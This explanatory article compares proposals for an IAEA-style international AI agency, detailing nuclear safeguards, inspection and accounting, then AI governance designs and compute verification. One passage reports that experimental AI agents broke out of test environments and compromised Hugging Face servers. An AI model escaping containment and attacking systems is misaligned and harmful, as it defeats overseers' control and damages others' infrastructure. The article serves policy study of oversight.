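# An international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and whether national AI laws should proceed in parallel

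## What the IAEA is and how it checks on states

An international AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would do for advanced AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna does for nuclear energy. Since 2023, scientists, AI companies, heads of government and the UN Secretary-General have put forward versions of the idea. Companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, but a model that helps someone mount a cyberattack or grow a pathogen can harm people anywhere. No national parliament has authority over all the developers whose products reach its citizens. An agency with worldwide membership might do better, but governments could take years to negotiate one, and parliaments have to decide whether to pass their own AI laws in the meantime or wait for an international agreement.

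Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Governments normally sign a treaty first and ratify it later, which means formally accepting it as binding, often after a vote in parliament. Implementing legislation is the national law that gives a treaty effect inside a country, for instance by requiring companies to keep the records that their government has promised to hand over.

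### An agency with two jobs

The IAEA was founded in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed such a body to the UN General Assembly, and has 182 member states. Its founding treaty, the Statute, opened for signature on 26 October 1956 but could take effect only after eighteen states had ratified it. These had to include at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, presumably because an atomic agency would have been of little use without the countries that had the technology.

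Article II of the Statute gives the agency two objectives: to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that the help it gives or supervises does not further any military purpose. This pairing of promotion and control is the agency's dual mandate. The agency's 1965 safeguards document, reprinted in the briefing book chapter *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), gives the reason for the pairing, which is that the technology for peaceful nuclear energy is closely coupled with the technology for producing weapons material. For example, an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also enrich uranium for a bomb.

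Article III authorizes the agency to pursue its objectives by supporting research, arranging supplies of material and equipment, training scientists, administering safeguards and writing safety standards.

Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The seventieth session opened in Vienna on 14 September 2026, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). The Conference approves the budget, admits new members and can suspend a persistent offender by a two-thirds majority. Between sessions, a Board of Governors with 35 member states runs the agency. The Board meets roughly every quarter, according to The Korea Times (2026).

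The Statute's rules for filling the Board favour countries with large nuclear industries. Each outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology. If any of eight world regions has no country among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms under regional quotas. A leading nuclear country can therefore expect to keep its seat, but it has one vote like every other member and no veto. The Board decides by simple majority, except on the budget and any other question it has chosen to put to a two-thirds vote. It also appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval. Neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from any government.

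### Where the duty to accept inspectors comes from

The IAEA checks states' declarations about their nuclear material through safeguards, which consist of accounting, inspections and monitoring. Joining the agency does not by itself open a state's plants to inspection. Article III of the Statute lets the agency apply safeguards to materials and equipment that it has supplied or supervised, but for anything else it needs a request from the state or from the parties to an arrangement. A separate treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Each of these states concludes its own safeguards agreement with the agency.

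The template for those agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists cite as INFCIRC/153. A state that signs an agreement on this model accepts safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" in all its peaceful nuclear activities, for the sole purpose of verifying that none of it goes into nuclear explosives. Source material is natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material is plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Lawyers call this a comprehensive safeguards agreement because it covers all such material in the state's peaceful nuclear activities.

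There are two other kinds of agreement. A few states outside the NPT, including India and Pakistan, have item-specific agreements that cover only listed facilities and materials. The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have voluntary offer agreements, under which they list eligible facilities and the agency chooses which to inspect. These agreements responded to a complaint that the inspection rules were unfair. According to *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, from the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected in 1967 to a rule that put inspectors only in countries without nuclear weapons. The United States signed its agreement in November 1977, and it took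 effect in December 1980.

Inspectors have less freedom under a comprehensive agreement than the Statute might suggest. Article XII of the Statute gives those who check the agency's own projects "access at all times to all places and data", but the 1972 template for comprehensive agreements limits routine inspectors to the records and to "strategic points" agreed in advance by the state and the agency. The template also commits the agency to ask for the minimum information, protect industrial secrets and avoid hampering the state's economic development. A state may reject a proposed inspector, though the agency can take repeated refusals to the Board.

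### Books, reports and balances

Verification starts with the national system that each state under a comprehensive agreement must run to account for and control nuclear material. The state divides its nuclear sites into material balance areas, which are small and well-bounded enough to measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Operators measure the material, estimate their measurement error, take physical inventories and keep the records for at least five years. Uranium ore is exempt, and the full procedures begin when material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

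The state bases its declarations on these books. It must submit an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also supplies design information on each facility, so that the agency can decide where to measure and where to put seals and cameras. After that, it reports every change in inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened, and submits a material balance report within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. If the state believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount of material, it must file a special report without delay.

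A material balance works like a shop's stock control. The accountant starts from the last physical count, adds what came in and subtracts what went out, which gives the book inventory. Then someone counts what is actually there. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

If a plant starts the period with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, its books should show 105 kg. If the operator then counts only 99 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for.

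That figure alone proves nothing, because every weighing and chemical assay carries some error. The template requires the agency to state the limits of accuracy along with the amount. If the operator measures each of the four quantities to within one per cent (one standard deviation) and the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(1.00² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.99²), or about 1.4 kg. A gap of 6 kg is more than four times as large, so measurement error is unlikely to explain it. If the measurements are good only to three per cent, the combined error is about 4.3 kg, and a gap of 6 kg would sometimes appear at a plant that had diverted nothing.

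### How much material, and how quickly

The agency judges whether a gap is dangerous using a unit called the significant quantity. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount of nuclear material with which a state might be able to build a nuclear bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20 per cent of that isotope. A state would need 125 kg of uranium at 20 per cent enrichment to hold that much uranium-235, but only about 28 kg at 90 per cent. The significant quantities allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not the same as critical masses.

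The 6 kg of plutonium in the example is three quarters of a significant quantity. The problem is harder at larger plants. If a plant has ten times the stock and its measurements are also accurate to one per cent, the uncertainty on its balance is about 14 kg. That is well over a significant quantity, so accounting alone could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb.

Speed is the other half of the inspection goal. The template defines the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection" of diversion, meaning the removal of significant quantities from peaceful use, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. What counts as timely depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components. The glossary's estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else:

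| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of these, unirradiated mixtures and scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months |

The agency has two goals at each facility. The first is to be able to conclude, for each balance period, that nobody has diverted a significant quantity, whether at once or gradually. The second is to be able to rule out an abrupt diversion of that amount within each calendar year, so inspectors make interim checks between the main stocktakings, more often where material could be quickly converted for use in a weapon. These goals come from criteria the agency developed for each type of facility between 1988 and 1995. It has since moved to approaches tailored to each state,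 with performance targets for the routes by which that state could plausibly obtain weapons material.

### Inspectors, seals and cameras

The agency carries out three kinds of inspection. Ad hoc inspections check the initial report and later changes to it. Routine inspections compare reports with records and verify where the material is, what it is and how much there is. Special inspections go beyond both. Before a routine visit, the agency gives 24 hours' notice at processing plants and sealed stores that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may also make some visits unannounced, chosen by random sampling. State officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay them. The template also caps inspection effort, which for a reactor is limited to a sixth of an inspector-year, or 50 days on site.

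With so few days available, inspectors cannot weigh everything at each visit, so they rely on containment and surveillance to preserve earlier findings. An inspector who has measured a container fixes a seal to it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement still holds. Cameras cover the places where someone could move material between visits. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency in 2025 carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, took nearly 1,000 samples, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. The visits covered more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* from the Egyptian news site Elbalad News, so inspectors visited each site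 about twice that year on average.

Inspectors would first look for ordinary explanations for the missing 6 kg. The sender and receiver may have weighed the incoming 20 kg differently, or some of the plutonium may be stuck in pipes or gone with the waste. Inspectors can compare the balance report with the plant's operating records, where the operator must note what it did to find the cause of any accidental or unmeasured loss. They can also check the calibration of the scales, observe the sampling, take duplicate samples for analysis elsewhere and measure the stock themselves. The agency can require the state to clarify or expand any of its reports.

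Inspectors also have to consider that someone took the missing material. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) among the known methods of concealment. The operator removes a little at a time so that the loss looks like measurement error. Camera footage and seals can help detect this. The plant's earlier balances can also help, because measurement errors should fall on both sides of zero, while theft pushes the figure in one direction.

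If the state's explanations are still inadequate, the agency can make a special inspection, which covers information or places beyond the routine ones. It must first consult the state and get its agreement to the additional access. A state that disagrees can take the question to the Board or to arbitration, but if the Board decides that an action is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to take it immediately, even if the dispute is unresolved.

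### From the inspectors' findings to the Security Council

After the physical inventory, the agency tells the state its conclusions for each material balance area. Analysts in Vienna then combine the accounts, inspection results, samples and other information about the country, and the agency reports its conclusions each year in a Safeguards Implementation Report. According to the glossary, absolute assurance is impossible. The agency offers "credible assurances" and the possibility of discovery as a deterrent, though nobody can measure the deterrent effect.

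Article XII of the Statute sets out how the agency handles non-compliance. Inspectors report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to put matters right and reports any non-compliance it finds to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The 1972 template sets a lower threshold for reporting a state. The Board may make the same reports if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, so it does not need proof of a weapons programme. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

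Some reports go to the Board and the Security Council at the same time. One example is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Director General's report of 4 June on Iran.

The IAEA has few penalties of its own. It can cut off its assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and suspend a member's rights. A state that receives no help from the agency has little to lose from these penalties. The agency leaves sanctions and force to the UN Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear-weapon states each hold a veto.

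### What the Additional Protocol of 1997 added

The accounting cycle is good at checking material that a state has declared but poor at finding material that it has hidden. In the early 1990s, some states with comprehensive agreements, most famously Iraq, were found to have nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The agency already had the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards covered all peaceful nuclear material in such states, declared or not, but its methods centred on declared sites.

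The IAEA responded with a programme, begun in 1993, to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. Existing agreements allowed some of the new measures. The rest needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the Board adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that does so also reports on things the accounting cycle does not cover, including uranium mines and concentration plants, stocks of material not yet pure enough for the full procedures, material the agency has exempted, and certain wastes. It also gives inspectors access to more locations. In its report on its work in 2024, the IAEA said the protocol had significantly increased its ability to verify the peaceful use of all nuclear material.

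The protocol is optional, and its effect shows in what the agency is prepared to conclude. A state with both instruments can earn the "broader conclusion" that all its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For other states the agency normally vouches only for what they declared. Elbalad News gives these results for 2025:

| Instruments in force | States | The agency's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
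| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated protocol for states with little nuclear material | 11 | None |
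| Voluntary offer agreement | 5 | Material in the selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, cited the same 75 and 63 in a statement to the Board. Twenty-eight years after the protocol's adoption, the agency could give its strongest assurance for about two fifths of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. An IAEA report of 2025 counted 191 states with agreements in force, and the difference is probably North Korea, where the agency does no checking. Most of the remaining states are not under suspicion. In many cases, either the state has not accepted the protocol or the agency has not finished its checks.

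### Nuclear safety works differently

The IAEA works on both nuclear safeguards and nuclear safety. Safeguards are meant to detect governments that turn peaceful nuclear material into weapons, while safety work deals with accidents and covers reactor design, operator training, radiation doses and emergency plans. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" do not always make clear which of the two they mean.

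The agency's powers over safety are much weaker. Under Article III of the Statute, it writes safety standards and applies them to its own operations and to projects it assists. It applies them to a state's other nuclear activities only if the state asks. If a country builds a power station without the agency's help, the standards are advice, and the national regulator decides whether the plant may run. The IAEA (2025) report to the General Conference on a year of safety work therefore describes assistance and services to member states, including countries considering nuclear power for the first time.

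The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a separate treaty of 1994, keeps this division of labour. It binds its parties to general obligations and makes each responsible for the plants on its own territory. The parties check compliance through peer review. Each writes a report on how it meets its obligations and sends officials to periodic meetings, where the other parties question them. The convention provides for neither plant inspections nor a board to rule on compliance, so a government that ignores its peers' criticism risks little more than embarrassment.

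### The national law underneath

Both systems depend on legislation that only states can pass. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to have a legislative framework and a regulator, because the convention itself cannot license or close reactors.

Safeguards also depend on domestic law. A comprehensive safeguards agreement takes effect when the IAEA receives written notice that the state has met its own statutory and constitutional requirements. The state promises to account for its nuclear material, but a company may hold the plutonium, so domestic law has to require the company to measure its stock, open its books and admit inspectors. The state also has to issue the inspectors' visas and give the agency any protection against liability for nuclear damage that its own nationals have.

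A state with good national arrangements also receives lighter inspection. Under the 1972 template, when the agency decides how many routine inspections a facility needs, it must consider how effective the state's accounting system is, how promptly reports arrive and how independent the system is of the operators whose material it tracks. In its tailored approaches, the agency also considers whether the national authority carries out its own inspections or audits. International inspectors therefore start from the national regulator's work and test it, and under the template they must avoid unnecessary duplication.

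On paper, a state cannot use its own law to get out of its safeguards agreement. Iran's parliament voted in June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. That September, the Director General told the Board that national law may create obligations at home but not for the agency, and that the safeguards agreement remained in force (IAEA, 2025). A year after the vote, inspectors had still not been able to verify 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium, according to the IAEA (2026) statement to the June Board.

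## What "an IAEA for AI" could mean

The IAEA writes safety standards, inspects nuclear sites, holds governments responsible for what their companies do, and helps its members use nuclear technology. An AI agency could do some of these jobs without the others, and people who call for "an IAEA for AI" often want only some of them. Proposals differ in whether the body would set standards, whether it would inspect, whether it would check companies and data centres or the governments that regulate them, and whether it would also share the benefits of AI. These choices determine how much power governments would have to hand over and how much national law they would need.

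### Inspectors for the largest projects

OpenAI published an early version of the idea in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than today's. An international authority would oversee any project above a set level of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict how widely a company deployed a model and set the level of security required for it.

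These powers go beyond those of the IAEA, which cannot order a power company to limit a reactor's output. The authority OpenAI proposes would be closer to a licensing regulator with worldwide jurisdiction. It would deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say. Models well below the threshold would need neither licences nor audits. The proposal gives the authority no part in spreading the benefits of AI.

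OpenAI suggested that companies first voluntarily adopt parts of what such an agency might one day require, and that individual countries then implement them. Three years later, the companies were still at the voluntary stage. In September 2026, OpenAI and five other companies signed a White House accord on safety measures that has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

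### An agency that grows out of national rules

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) follows the IAEA model more closely. The proposed International AI Agency would develop standards for frontier AI, carry out monitoring and inspections, and promote research, access and shared benefits. It would therefore combine oversight with promotion, as the IAEA does under its dual mandate. Belfield's examples of shared benefits include training, computing infrastructure and joint projects that use AI for public goods.

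The agency would build on national regulation. Companies would notify their government before a very large training run, describe how they protect the model from theft, report large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and share the results of safety tests. Belfield expects both governments and companies to push for harmonised rules, because governments worry that others will undercut them with laxer regulation and companies do not want to supply the same information to a dozen regulators in different formats. The agency would turn shared practice into common standards and check that countries followed them.

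Belfield sets out five phases:

1. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, evaluate a new generation of frontier models.
2. The institutes set up secure ways to share information and carry out joint tests and research.
3. Governments use the series of international AI summits to harmonise their rules into common standards.
4. Monitoring begins, at first by comparing what companies have published with what they promised and with independent findings. Trials of remote monitoring follow.
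5. Auditors visit the largest data centres, where they might examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering.

Inspection comes last, and Belfield calls it a long-term goal. The IAEA did not agree on its model for comprehensive inspections until more than a decade after its founding.

Belfield calls the common standards "safeguards", but they cover risk assessments, information security and tests of dangerous capabilities. In the nuclear field, most of that would count as safety or security work. Belfield's agency would therefore use the IAEA's stronger powers in areas where the IAEA itself has only weak ones.

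The plan also depends on national rules remaining in force. In January 2025, President Trump revoked US Executive Order 14110, one of Belfield's starting points.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. It would judge whether a country's own AI regulation meets an agreed standard and whether the country can enforce it, and it would normally have no contact with companies. The proposal excludes systems that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

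Civil aviation and shipping already work in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how each state oversees aviation and publishes the results. It does not license pilots or bar airlines, and national authorities enforce its standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. In shipping, ports can turn away or detain vessels from states that fail to comply with key International Maritime Organization standards.

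The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, assesses both whether a country has the right laws and whether its authorities achieve eleven defined outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that many states that are not full members adopt the FATF's standards because they see doing so as in their own interest.

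For AI, a group of states would found the organization and agree on minimum standards with it. The organization would examine each country's laws and its capacity to enforce them, then grant or refuse certification. Participating states would use their trade laws to penalize uncertified countries by refusing imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to them.

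Trager and colleagues consider a stricter version in which a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Under most agreements, punishing a violator takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to the others. If the restrictions are already law everywhere, they apply unless governments go to the trouble of lifting them. But founding members would find this version harder to agree on, and the departure of one large market could start a wider collapse. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, includes the import ban among the standards countries would have to meet.

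The import ban looks like the weakest part of the design because a customs officer cannot see which AI model helped to write the software in a car. Airport officials, by comparison, know which country an aircraft comes from. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products. Chips are easier to stop at a border, so enforcement would probably rely more on the export restrictions.

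### One violation under each system

If a company secretly trains a model above the legal threshold, direct inspection gives the international agency its own chance of finding out. Inspectors compare the records and equipment on site with the government's declaration of the country's large data centres and training runs. If they do not match, the agency asks the government to explain and can take the case to its board. The agency's finding concerns a particular training run at a particular site.

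Under certification, the national regulator has to catch the company. International auditors later examine the regulator. They check whether the law requires a licence before training starts, and whether officials can confirm that a project ran on the hardware the company named and have punished earlier offenders. The auditors may never hear of this run, but if they find that the regulator regularly misses such cases, the country could lose its certificate, which would hurt all its AI companies.

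Certification protects secrets better because foreign officials do not need to see a company's code or the numerical weights that make up a trained model. This matters to the countries with leading companies, because a rival could use an inspectorate to learn how the best models work. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the IAEA this way. They also expect a national regulator to respond faster than an international one when a company breaks the rules.

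Inspection works better than certification when the government itself is the suspect. Nobody would trust a state's own regulator to report a secret bomb programme. Similarly, a certifying body could miss a government that passed a good law and then quietly exempted a favoured company. The choice between inspection and certification therefore depends on whether the main worry is careless companies or dishonest governments.

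In practice, the two overlap. Belfield describes them as points on a spectrum, and IAEA inspectors start from each country's own accounts. Trager and colleagues would let their organization monitor companies directly in countries that request it, which could suit governments that cannot afford a large regulator. They also suggest it might track the location and ownership of AI chips, which would give auditors some evidence independent of the government they were assessing.

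### What each system needs from national law

Direct inspection needs a national law that gives international officials rights against private companies. The government must be able to make data centre operators declare their equipment, keep records and admit inspectors, and to penalise companies that refuse. It must also protect the trade secrets that inspectors see. If the agency only verifies declarations, the country does not strictly need its own rules on when a model is safe enough to release. An authority like the one OpenAI proposed would need far more from national law, which would have to make the authority's restrictions on deployment binding.

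Certification needs a whole regulatory system. Trager and colleagues sketch one built on three kinds of licence:

- Developers would need a licence for each model above a compute threshold, for which they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP as an example. Before training, they would give the regulator details of the data, training procedure and hardware.
- Companies that use more than a certain amount of compute would need a licence of their own, which would depend on their security and their record of compliance.
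- Operators of data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips would also need one. They would have to account for the chips they buy, refuse service to unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

The country would also need liability rules, penalties, a competent regulator and the trade restrictions. The figures are illustrative, and the model threshold would have to change over time. Belfield puts the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the suggested threshold.

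Certification therefore leaves more control with national governments but depends more on their parliaments, because a country with no AI law has nothing to certify. Trager and colleagues assume that the leading states will have started to regulate by the time the organization exists.

### Dividing the work among several bodies

Ho and colleagues divide the possible functions among four types of institution. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and widen access to them, like the vaccine alliance Gavi. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together and give them computing power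 and access to advanced models, as CERN does for physicists with shared equipment.

The IAEA would fall under two of these headings. Ho and colleagues cite the agency as a precedent for the Governance Organization and its nuclear fuel bank as a precedent for the Collaborative. There is a case for keeping these roles separate in AI, because distributing powerful general-purpose models also spreads their potential for harm. But combining them could let an agency offer access to advanced AI as a reward for accepting strict rules.

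Ho and colleagues also say that the need for monitoring depends on the aim. In their scheme, harmonising regulation requires standards and help applying them, but no monitoring. Monitoring becomes necessary when the aim is to manage rivalry between states, because states have reason to cheat and to suspect each other of cheating. It could be as light as self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change, or as heavy as inspecting large data centres. More intrusive monitoring will be harder for states to agree on.

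Cha's 2024 proposal draws on the IAEA's safety work rather than its safeguards. An AI agency with the same limited powers could advise, but national regulators would decide whether to allow a model. Because of these limits, states could accept the agency more easily than inspectors, but it could do little about a government that ignored its advice.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Removing such a model's safety training takes very little computing power, and visits to large data centres would not reveal it. The paper therefore calls for a multilateral body with a role like the IAEA's, combined with chips that can confirm what software they are running.

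### The scientists' letter of October 2026

The newest proposal is narrower and concerns AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published it as an open letter on 13 October 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*, the letter had 463 signatories from 34 countries. In July, more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environments and compromised servers at Hugging Face, which makes tools for building AI applications. Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported incidents of their own.

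The signatories want organizations to keep such models off outside networks by default (air-gapping). They also want an international body to standardize safer ways of connecting the models to the internet. Organizations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would keep a register and eventually make the incidents public.

This body would have no inspectors, at least as dpa-AFX quotes the letter, and it would not share benefits. Its register would depend on companies reporting their own failures. The signatories consider voluntary commitments inadequate, so national law would need to require companies to report and penalise those that don't.

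The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun did not sign the letter. According to CNA, he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risk. The letter is partly consistent with this view, since it attributes some incidents to "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. But containment standards and incident registers are meant to address engineering failures, so LeCun's objection counts more against an agency for superintelligence than against this one.

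### The designs compared

| Design | Sets standards? | Inspects? | Whom does it check? | Shares benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, for comparison | Yes, though its safety standards are mostly advice | Yes | Governments, through visits to nuclear sites | Yes |
| OpenAI's authority | Tests compliance with them | Yes | The largest AI projects | No |
| Belfield's International AI Agency | Yes | Yes, in its last phase | Companies and data centres | Yes |
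| Trager and colleagues' International AI Organization | Yes | Audits national systems, and companies if a state asks | Governments | Yes, or through a separate body |
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues) | No | No | Nobody | Knowledge only |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues) | Yes | Perhaps | Governments or large data centres | No |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues) | No | No | Nobody | Yes |
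| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | No | No | Nobody | Safety research only |
| Body with the IAEA's safety powers (after Cha) | Yes, mostly as advice | Only at a state's request | Governments | Advice and assistance |
| Body in the scientists' letter | Yes, for containment and alignment | No, but it receives incident reports | Organizations that build, test or deploy cyber-capable models | No |

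The designs also differ on which states would start the agency. Trager and colleagues would seek a broad agreement while a smaller group of states made a start. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of US-China hostility, American export controls on chips and fears of espionage. Robinson's proposed agency would start from an agreement between the United States and China by 2028.

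The choice of founders affects how much of the industry an agency would cover. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Gomes, the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent, so an agency founded by these two governments could cover about nine tenths of it. An agency of the United States and its allies would also cover most of it, but could not tell Washington what Chinese developers were doing.

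### Which existing bodies come close

Four existing institutions do some of this work, and people sometimes propose them as the start of an agency. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the UN had announced two of them by September 2025, an international scientific panel similar to the IPCC and a "global dialogue" on AI governance.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI corresponds to the Commission that Ho and colleagues describe. It can assess evidence and give governments a common account of the risks, which might help them agree on standards later. It does not set standards, inspect anyone or distribute technology. The IAEA also supports research, but that similarity is not enough to make the Panel an "IAEA for AI", because almost any scientific committee shares it.

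The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss rules and compare experience. It is a little like the IAEA's General Conference, but with no agency to oversee. Governments could use it to prepare a treaty, but it cannot bind them and has no staff to check what they do.

The network of AI safety institutes has more of the technical skill that inspection would require. Belfield's 2024 list has ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU AI Office. The institutes can test models and develop common methods. The British and American institutes agreed to share information, exchange staff and run at least one joint test. If the members agreed on a procedure and their governments wrote it into law, it would in effect become an international standard.

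The network has no treaty behind it and no right of entry. Its institutes depend on permission, which either a company or its government can withdraw. CNA reports that the Trump administration stopped American companies from giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to their models, then lifted the block on 11 October 2026. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement cannot lawfully shut out the IAEA in this way.

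The EU AI Office, by contrast, has legal authority but only regional reach. It is part of the European Commission and supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can demand information from these companies, evaluate their models and fine them. The Office is more powerful than the IAEA in one respect, because it deals with companies directly. But it enforces EU law and has no mandate to verify that the American or Chinese government has kept its promises.

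The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October 2026 that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks from rogue AI systems, according to CNA. That is a strong claim after the Hugging Face attack, which involved experimental agents that were still being tested. The Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market, and it is much less certain to cover a model that an American company is still testing in the United States.

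## What AI inspectors could measure

IAEA inspectors can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium because nobody can build a nuclear bomb without such material. An AI agency would need something comparable to measure. Training a frontier model takes data, algorithms, electricity and computing power. Data and algorithms take up little space, and almost every industry uses electricity, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes accounting for computing power. Training one frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the chips are expensive and fairly hard to hide.

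Inspectors could count AI chips, look for the data centres that house them, check what the chips are doing, test the finished models or examine how developers work. The later items on this list are closer to the danger but harder to measure.

### Chips

Like plutonium, chips are physical objects that very few organizations can make. Each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to Belfield, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of those chips. An agency could count chips at the factory and follow each one to a registered data centre. Manufacturers and owners would keep records, governments would collect them, and inspectors would check a random sample of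 chips from manufacture to destruction.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. An inspector who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI has traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific facilities, although it looked only for large sites.

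A state joining the agency could leave some of its chips out of its first declaration, or buy more from smugglers later. It could not easily make its own in secret, because a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to remain true for some years.

Even if inspectors counted every chip correctly, they would not know what the chips were doing, because the same chip can be used to train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather.

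### Data centres and their electricity

Any country with good satellites can look for large data centres without the host government's permission, because their cooling equipment is visible from above. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. They warn that their detection limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

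Smaller data centres are hard to spot. One with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

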